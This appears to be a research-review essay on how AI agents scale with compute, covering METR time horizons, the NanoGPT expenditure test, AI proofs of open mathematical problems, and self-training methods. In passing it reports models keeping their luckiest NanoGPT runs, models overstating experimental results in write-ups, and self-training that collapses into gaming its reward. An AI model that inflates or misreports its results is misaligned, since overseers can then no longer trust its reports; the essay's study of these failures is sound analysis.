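All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, which uses an AI model to grade replies in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. If this explained the HealthBench result, it would suggest that more compute will also help little in much of medicine, law and management, where an agent can't check its answers by running tests.

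The experiment gives a reason to doubt it. In half of the runs, the model received its exact score after every reply, so it did have a checker. Even then, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 when the model received no score.

The format better explains the early plateau. The model has no patient to question and no tests to order, and it can't look anything up. It writes a reply and perhaps a few redrafts. Redrafting did help, but almost all of the benefit came within three submissions, which don't take many tokens. A lack of tools can't fully explain the plateau, though, because Humanity's Last Exam gives models no tools either and they kept improving for millions of tokens. Its questions have exact answers that may take a long derivation, which a good reply to a worried patient doesn't need.

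McFadyen and colleagues found that one long run beat the median score for all replies 50% of the time, while the best of ten short runs with the same total computing budget beat it 78% of the time. A model that rereads its own drafts seems to stay close to its first approach, and starting over lets it try a different one.

Choosing the best of ten replies requires the physicians' criteria, which a real patient doesn't have. On their own, the models often wrote a good reply and then replaced it with a worse one. So the format probably explains why a single long run stops improving, while without a way to check them, extra replies would be of little use to a real patient. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including that the grader, a small model from 2024, can't recognise further improvement.

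HealthBench is therefore weak evidence about fields without a checker. METR's latest tests are more relevant. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports them, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a second-hand summary. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show how well models handle work that depends on judgement, but the summary gives no figures on whether a larger budget would help.

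### Time horizons

Benchmark scores are hard to compare because every benchmark has its own mixture of easy and hard tasks. METR's time horizon puts models on a common scale. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it, and then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster.

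METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By May 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The horizon depends heavily on the budget. AISI estimated that the best models' 80% horizon on its hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

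A success rate that rises with the logarithm of the budget and a horizon that rises much faster may sound like different findings, but they can describe the same behaviour. Suppose the odds of success fall with the length of the task, *T*, and rise with the budget, *B*, in this way:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a - b\ln T + c\ln B$$

On tasks of a fixed length, *P* climbs roughly in step with the logarithm of *B* until it gets close to 100%. To find the horizon, hold *P* at 80% and solve for *T*:

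$$T_{80} = \text{constant}\times B^{\,c/b}$$

This is a power law, so every time the budget doubles, the horizon grows by the same percentage. In AISI's figures, 20 times the tokens gives 7 times the horizon, so the exponent *c*/*b* is ln 7 / ln 20, or about 0.65.

The 80% horizon is less certain than it looks. METR (2026) notes that it derives its 50% and 80% horizons from a single curve with two adjustable parameters, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can appear to get worse at tasks it does reliably. AISI fits a similar curve, so its 14-hour estimate depends partly on the shape it chose.

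AI agents' time horizons are also much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the tasks agents can complete with 80% reliability are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google, tens of times shorter than benchmark trends imply.

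Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour neat tasks a program can mark. Some of it probably arises because METR times people who are new to the problem, while an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Naam's explanation seems right for most of the rest, so the horizons quoted here apply to neat tasks that a program can mark.

### Where people overtake the agent

METR's RE-Bench is a set of open-ended engineering problems in machine learning, such as making a model train better within a time limit. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker (joelbkr) recalls that he and his colleagues at METR expected the models of the time to stall quickly on these problems, but scores never quite leveled off as they collected more data.

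According to a footnote in the post, the graph counts the number of attempts, and the score from a single attempt does usually level off with time. RE-Bench lets an agent see its score as it works, so a simple program can launch many attempts and keep the best. The straight line therefore comes from parallel attempts with a good checker, which is close to the ideal case for the formula. This is a reason for caution about predicting an early plateau, but it isn't evidence that the models were learning from their work.

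People learn as they work, and on long tasks they tend to catch up with agents that were ahead at the start. In July, METR (2026) introduced a way to measure this, called the expenditure horizon. A person and an agent each get the same budget to improve a piece of software, and the horizon is the budget at which they achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

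METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. In two years, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record. It estimated from these that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost of a 1% improvement hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

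METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to cover their own running costs and their experiments, and started them from the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Training times vary from run to run, and these two models had kept their luckiest results, so their apparent gains disappeared when METR ran their final versions again. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 improved by about 1%.

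People overtook the agents because people's gains rose in proportion to spending, while the newer agents' gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending. Proportional growth always overtakes logarithmic growth eventually. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 brought the agents about as much as going from $500 to $1,000, but it brought a person ten times as much.

METR couldn't just run a successful agent twice because, by its account, agents find only certain kinds of improvement, and a second run mostly finds the same ones. In the formula, *p* is high for a few ideas and close to zero for the others. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them rearrangements of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the best two models' ideas were usable, but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs".

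The human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and that experience didn't help them find new records any faster. Their tools and intuition improved, but the remaining ideas got harder, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This may be why the price of a 1% improvement stayed level. If so, people were overtaking the agents partly because they were learning on the job, which Byrnes says language models can't do. Two interviews aren't enough to establish this.

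The dollar figures are very rough. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments took 70% to 90% of the agents' spending, and METR thinks they wasted much of it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that several stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out too late for the test. METR expects that agents will eventually stay ahead of people at every budget, which would make the expenditure horizon meaningless.

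### Bigger tasks and bigger bills

Spending on AI runs has grown enormously, and Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes. One is that agents do larger tasks. If an agent completes a task that is twice as long and uses twice the tokens, its cost relative to a person's wage stays the same. The other, which people often assume is behind recent progress, is that a model spends more and more for each hour of human work it replaces. This is the worrying case, since the increase can continue only until the model costs as much as the person.

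For any given model, Redwood expects cost to rise in proportion to task length at first and then much faster. It guesses that in the steep part, doubling the horizon on easily checked work might take eight times the compute, so the horizon would grow with the cube root of compute. It suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing bigger jobs at about the same relative cost, which goes against the philosopher Toby Ord's concern about the cost of scaling. Redwood's graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it.

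For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI took the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a person would need. Token counts rose with human time by a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so the tokens used per hour of human work stayed level or fell as tasks got longer.

Estimates based on time horizons are less favourable. With the exponent of 0.65 from AISI's hacking tasks, a task twice as long needs about 2.9 times the tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from failed attempts, which are left out when only the successful run with the fewest tokens is counted, but which affect an 80% time horizon. Long tasks may take fairly few tokens to complete once and many more to complete reliably.

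With the horizon's exponent, you can estimate what a year's work would cost. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 143 times the 14-hour horizon that AISI measured with 50 million tokens. The budget would have to be

$$B = 50\text{ million}\times 143^{1/0.65}\approx 100\text{ billion tokens}$$

A year of reliable work from a machine would cost about $120,000 at $60 for 50 million tokens, the most that AISI paid for a run in March. A person would cost $300,000 at METR's figure of $150 an hour, so on these numbers a company could already buy the work from a machine for less than half the price.

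The exponent comes from two rounded measurements, and the answer is extremely sensitive to it. The year's work would take 7 billion tokens with an exponent of 1, but nearly 150 trillion, costing about $175 million, with Redwood's exponent of one third. The length of long tasks is also uncertain, because METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that it estimates at eight hours or more.

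Some evidence comes from slightly larger budgets. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks in MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The same exponent predicts a horizon of about 98 hours, or two and a half working weeks, for a billion tokens, which is a decent fit. But a model rebuilding a program can check its work against the original, and few year-long projects have a finished version to check against.

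The larger problem is that the calculation extrapolates an exponent measured between 2 and 14 hours to 2,000 hours, which works only if a year-long task requires nothing that a day-long task doesn't. That is the point in dispute, and Byrnes thinks a year-long task does require something more. Someone who spends a year on a project learns a great deal from it, and their work in the last month depends on what they learned earlier.

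METR also points out that a thousand one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A task counts as long if its parts depend on each other, as when you debug a complicated system and each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only if you know what you have already tried. A model with fixed weights has to keep track of all that in its context window and in summaries of earlier work. If this stops being enough at, say, 300 hours, the chance of success on longer tasks falls to zero, and 100 billion tokens would solve nothing that 10 billion didn't. Extending the curve past 300 hours assumes that no such limit exists. Drawing a plateau immediately after the last data point is just as much an assumption, as METR's staff learned from RE-Bench.

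## Results on unsolved problems, with and without a way to check answers

In January 2025 Byrnes wrote in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. That changed in 2026, when AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. His argument is less affected, because he had already granted that proof assistants could take an AI a long way in mathematics, and his concern was fields that have no such tool. That same year, AI systems did much worse at research whose results are slow to assess or depend on somebody's opinion.

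### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity ν, pushed by an outside force *f*, the main equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\Delta u + f$$

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for settling whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth or can develop a blowup, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

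An easy way to construct a solution that reaches infinite speed is to choose the motion *u* first, then use the equation to calculate the force *f* that would cause it. Normally that force is infinite too. Clay's rules require a smooth force, so the enormous terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity have to cancel almost exactly. Most experts left *f* out because they assumed it made no difference. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that this term might be a way to make the equations break down.

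On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite. OpenAI had begun training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, it set groups of agents running that model to work on all the open Millennium problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to find a blowup.

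OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup there without an outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. About 88 hours after the first launch, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. If all of them had worked from start to finish, they would have used about a century of machine time.

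The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI executives told reporters that the work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

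People chose the problem, moved the agents around and circulated the best ideas, but by OpenAI's account they did not supply the mathematics. Credit for the approach is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year developing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with the help of language models, and in August they proved a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about this unpublished work had reached the company, but that he doesn't know how its model found the proof. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but cannot rule it out. Even on OpenAI's version, the rumour was useful,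 because anyone who hears that a problem has been solved knows that it is worth a large budget. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since proved a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained in November.

Besides searching, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and used the Euler result as a step towards the harder problem, much as Schmidhuber's problem solver became much faster after solving easier tasks. But what they learned was stored in text that other agents could read, not in the model's weights. Halfway through the run, OpenAI switched to a version of the model with better weights. That improvement came from training that had started before the run, so it probably owed little to the agents' discoveries.

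### 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* on-off switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*). By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume this hypothesis or a stronger one.

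On 16 October 2026 an internal Claude model found an algorithm that beats this limit. An OpenAI model found one the same day, so it is unlikely that either company just got lucky. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

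The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive *c*. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the *O*, it is still 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe has only around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. No computer will ever run the algorithm on a problem large enough for it to help, so experiments could not have led anyone to it, and only a proof could show that it works.

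Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. At Willison's rate, 14 million tokens would cost $700, about a nine-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes cost. An internal model may well cost more to run than the public one, and the $700 excludes what Anthropic spent on problems its models didn't solve. Still, the model disproved a hypothesis that had stood for 27 years, on a smaller budget than AISI gives a model for a single hacking task.

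Both companies had AI models translate their proofs into Lean. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes the work this left for people, mainly checking that the formal theorems match the printed ones. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, dealt with a second gap, which arose because the Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine while the papers counted them on something like an ordinary computer. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper does, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Within days two researchers had posted simpler proofs.

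In this case, people did most of the follow-up work. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, used the new algorithms to show that an ordinary computer can imitate any machine that guesses its answers (a standard theoretical model) with a similar saving in time. The Claude model that found the algorithm has the same weights as before, unless Anthropic has since trained it on the proof.

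### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers need some hidden pattern in their data to gain an exponential advantage. They turned this into a statement about polynomials. Take a polynomial *P* of degree *d* whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of an input measures how much *P* changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture says that for some fixed constant *C*,

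$$\max_i\ \mathrm{Inf}_i(P)\ \ge\ \left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{d}\right)^{C}$$

In words, if *P* varies a good deal, at least one of its inputs has a sizeable influence. A quantum algorithm that reads its data *T* times answers "yes" with a probability that is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. If an influential bit always exists, an ordinary computer can read that bit, fill in its value and look for the next one. On most random inputs, a manageable number of readings is then enough to determine the answer.

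Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, announced a proof on 6 November 2026. Its research system ran many instances of an Anthropic model, which UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies as the then-unreleased Fable 5.2. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), the system had a complete proof on its third day. PSI then had it work on related problems, and it improved the result twice.

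AI models produced the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean version. Two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four final theorems, although one of the paper's theorems also relies on an earlier result that nobody has formalised. David Turturean of PSI built the system, set the problem and reviewed the paper. The system also drew on published mathematics. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) traces the proof to earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, and identifies the key advance as a new inequality obtained by using determinants to pair up strings of bits.

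The two later improvements are the best sign in these three cases that a system built on its own finished result. PSI is developing memory systems for research, so its agents may have kept notes from one stage to the next. If they did, they learned the way OpenAI's agents did, through text that a model rereads.

### Search and accumulation

Runs vary widely in how much they gain from their own earlier work. A Claude model once tried 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that AI helped to prove in November 2026, and all of them failed. An Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician told it to try again, and this time it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and went much deeper. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound, a partial result on the same subject. The first session looks like plain search through separate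 guesses, while in the second the copies could follow up whatever looked promising.

At the other extreme, in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude spent 11 days translating a known proof into Lean. It proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them (97%) in the final proof, because Lean had approved each theorem before anything else depended on it. However, following a known proof spared Claude most of the work of choosing which theorems to aim for.

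### What Lean did for the searches

The order of events in the Navier–Stokes case is evidence against crediting these results to Lean. The agents had their proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. The agents may have tested pieces of the argument by computer as they went, but they picked out one correct argument from an enormous amount of text before Lean had checked the whole proof.

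To do this, the agents must have let through far fewer than one in ten unsound ideas, perhaps by attacking each other's arguments. That is much closer to discernment, at least within mathematics, than anything Byrnes could point to in January 2025. The agents may still have learned much of this discernment from checkers, through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

Lean contributed most clearly afterwards, by letting people trust results that nobody yet understood. In early October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks working out the AI's proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. Her husband recounts this in *Podcast about the Topic*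 (Aaronson, 2026) and quotes her complaint that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why it applied. A month later, an internal Claude model proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Lean had checked the proof when Anthropic released it, but no human mathematician had.

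The same systems that produced correct proofs explained them poorly. The first version of OpenAI's 3-SAT paper was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it, according to Novaknown, which cites the magazine Science. No program can reliably grade an explanation the way Lean can check a proof, so this gap is what one would expect if checkers had shaped most of the systems' skill.

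### Research without a quick verdict

Research on AI itself shows the contrast more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had developed. Two models that had never seen the human method each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

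Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had already studied without publishing their results. The agents completed all of the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two questions is a very small sample, and the judges already had their own answers in mind, which may have made them harder to please. Still, it is telling that the agents succeeded at the programming, where a program either runs or doesn't, and failed at the part that needed a person's approval.

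In *TASTE*, a test of choosing between AI safety proposals, the best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Sarah Wang reran it in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test has only 92 pairs, so the order of the models may not mean much. Random guessing would match the researchers on 55 or more pairs about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. The original 60% may therefore have been partly luck, and a score slightly below 50% could be bad luck. But chance can't explain why the models scored so far below the 77% estimated for a human expert, and there is no sign that a year of rapid progress in mathematics has improved this kind of judgement.

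AI agents did far better in the same field when they had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents could measure each fault before and after a change. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A method that lowers the score might still leave some of the real fault in place.

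### How much a checker explains

The strongest evidence that feedback matters is the comparison between the Anthropic agents, whose task had a score, and *TASTE*, which asked for an opinion. Both concern AI safety and date from August 2026, so subject and date can't account for much of the difference in results.

Epoch AI's test fits less neatly, because a training method does have a checker. You train a model with it and see how well the model does. The trouble is that each check is slow, expensive and noisy. Suppose that training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation σ, and a new method brings a true improvement δ. A standard rule of thumb for the number of runs needed with each method, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, is

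$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If the improvement is as large as the random variation between runs, testing it properly takes 16 runs with the old method and 16 with the new. At a hypothetical $100 a run, each test would cost $3,200, so a budget of a few thousand dollars would cover only one or two ideas. An agent that skips the repeats can test more ideas, but it will mistake lucky runs for real improvements, which may be how the models in Epoch AI's test came to overstate their results. Checking a proof in Lean costs very little by comparison and gives the same verdict every time.

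The resources needed for experiments would also explain why METR's agents fell behind people on the NanoGPT speedrun, where every idea was judged by timing, and why Anthropic's agents did well on models small enough that experiments took few resources. This can't explain the results in *TASTE*, which involves no experiments.

Differences in training data are another possible explanation. Mathematicians publish their proofs in full, and Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 works that a model could have learned from. AI companies keep many of their best training methods secret, so a model has probably read much less about which methods work. The newer models in Epoch AI's tests knew of the human method and did better than the models that didn't. They still fell short, so part of the difficulty is getting a known idea to work.

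The comparison with research also favours mathematics for reasons unrelated to checkers. OpenAI started on many problems and put its agents on the one that looked most promising, while Epoch AI fixed a single target in advance. That target was a method good enough to be worth copying, so the models had to match one of the best of many human attempts. An average researcher with the same budget might not have come close either. The mathematical results also came from stronger models with budgets up to a thousand times larger. Epoch AI tested public models, while OpenAI described the model that solved Navier–Stokes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

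These differences probably explain much of the gap between Navier–Stokes and Epoch AI's 15%. A fairer test would give a system like OpenAI's, with its thousands of agents and a budget in the millions, a research question that has no score, and have experts grade its answer and human answers blind. If the gap comes from stronger models and more money, the system should do well. If its judgement is reliable only in subjects where its training used checkers, the extra agents would mostly produce more work for the experts to reject.

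## Turning the work of a long run into lasting knowledge

OpenAI's agents recorded what they learned about the Navier–Stokes equations in text, so another copy of the model can build on it only by reading that text. Mathematicians who had found the same proof would also have become better at solving the next problem.

Byrnes emphasized this difference in the 2023 thread under Pope's essay. He wrote that a week on a project leaves him permanently smarter, and he thinks that changing weights can do things that filling a context window can't. As an analogy, he argued that no combination of sights and sounds could give somebody a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch in ten minutes, and that a crowd of that person's clones would do no better.

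The comparison works best for a subject that is new to the model. A context window can hold a chemistry textbook, but the weights determine how much the model can do with it. In a subject the model already knows from training, a few lines of advice may be enough.

His opponent in the thread replied that developers can usually move the results of long thinking into weights fairly easily, through what researchers call distillation. AlphaZero did this with every update. If that is right, what a system works out in context can still reach its weights, only later. The opponent allowed that distillation might not work for learning how to learn. That is a large exception, because in Byrnes's picture a good week's research consists mostly of deciding what to reread, what to skip and when to stop and think.

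### Notes that a model rereads

The easiest way to keep a result is to write it down. An agent saves files as it works or relies on compaction, and later steps start from the saved text.

AI companies are betting that this may be enough, according to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay from Dwarkesh Podcast. People often say that new employees take six months to become useful, and optimists hope to fit those six months into a context window. Six months is about 1,000 working hours. Reading nonstop for that long at 250 words a minute would cover 15 million words, or about 20 million tokens. That is 20 times the size of a million-token window, a gap that engineers might well close. But those tokens include only what the employee took in. The resulting skill was never written down, so a model would have to reconstruct it from the raw record each time.

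For now, long runs depend on compaction, which discards details before anyone knows which ones will matter. For example, it may discard an error message that looks trivial but would have explained a failure days later.

### Training on the model's own answers

A model can also change its weights by training on its own work. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) describes an early version in which the model answers a question several times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains on every line of reasoning that led to it. In 2023, Byrnes predicted that running this method in an endless loop would quickly go wrong.

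Two years later, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tried something close to that loop. The researchers had a small mathematics model answer each question 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At its best, the trained model scored about twice as well as the original on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, the improvement matched the gain from training on the true answers. With the largest, which had 17,398 problems, the score peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed.

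After the collapse, the model produced near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. The reward explains why. If the model gives answer *k* to a question with probability *p*ₖ, then over many attempts its average reward is

$$R = \max_k\, p_k$$

This reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose the model answers 12 in 45% of its attempts and 15, the right answer, in 40%. Training makes 12 more common, and because the mistake is now in the weights, it can distort later votes as well. The model can also earn full reward by giving one stock answer to every question, which is much easier than solving the problems.

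The researchers suggest stopping early, and using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. The method therefore still needs a checker for this step, although it was meant to work without one.

Voting needs answers that match exactly (*Semantic Voting*, 2025), so for proofs developers can train a model against an AI judge instead. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a model trained on the scores DeepSeekMath-V2 gave its proofs. The training turned recent failures into repair exercises and replayed rare successes to give the model time to learn from them. The researchers warn that this reward is costly and more vulnerable to "judge artifacts", meaning proofs that score well because of a quirk in the judge.

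### AlphaProof

Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a model can train against it for a long time without learning invalid ones. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's method to proving theorems in Lean. Its network takes an unfinished proof, proposes next steps and estimates how many remain. A search then tries the steps in Lean. The system trains on successful proofs and disproofs, but not on failed attempts.

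Chess always starts from the same position, but a system learning mathematics needs many problems to start from. The researchers had a language model translate about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. Training then took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

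The trained network could solve about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with only 300 steps of search per problem. Earlier versions of the network couldn't reach that level even with much more search. This supports the opponent's point that distillation works, but it also supports Byrnes, because better weights solved problems that longer thinking with the old weights did not.

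For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of the general network trains on these and becomes a specialist in that problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, excluding Olympiad geometry.

| Average computing per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
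|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Going from two minutes to 12 hours multiplies the computing by 360 and adds 4 or 5 points for each tenfold increase. Going from 12 hours to 500 days multiplies it by 1,000 and adds 5 or 6 points per tenfold increase. So training on variants at least kept the score rising at a similar rate. The comparison doesn't show how far search alone would have got with 500 days.

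At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of training on each, including one that only five contestants solved. Both of the problems it missed were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On past Olympiad problems, it solved 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. This may be partly due to its practice material, because the translator that produced it correctly translated 81% of algebra Olympiad problems on the first attempt but only 33% of combinatorics problems.

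Each specialist starts from the same general network, so what AlphaProof learns from one hard problem doesn't help it with the next. Competition problems also use a fixed set of concepts. Hubert and colleagues say that research requires adding new concepts, and that how to give AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting is still an open question. There has been some progress towards research since. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which language-model agents draft outlines of proofs and hand pieces of them to AlphaProof. AlphaProof Nexus settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

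Dwarkesh Podcast argues that for this kind of training to work elsewhere, a subject needs more than a good checker. It must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can practise on it at once in a simulator that always behaves the same way. Confirming that an agent ordered the right item from an online shop is easy, but Amazon would block a thousand agents rehearsing the same purchase, and building a realistic copy of every website is slow. The essay gives this as one reason AI has improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at programming.

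### Learning during a single task

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, also trained a model on the problem it was trying to solve, for about $500 per problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, has an open-weight OpenAI model make 512 attempts, scores them automatically, adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the best ones more likely, and repeats this 50 times. New attempts can start from good solutions saved earlier.

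Reinforcement learning normally tries to raise the average score. TTT-Discover tries to raise

$$J = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

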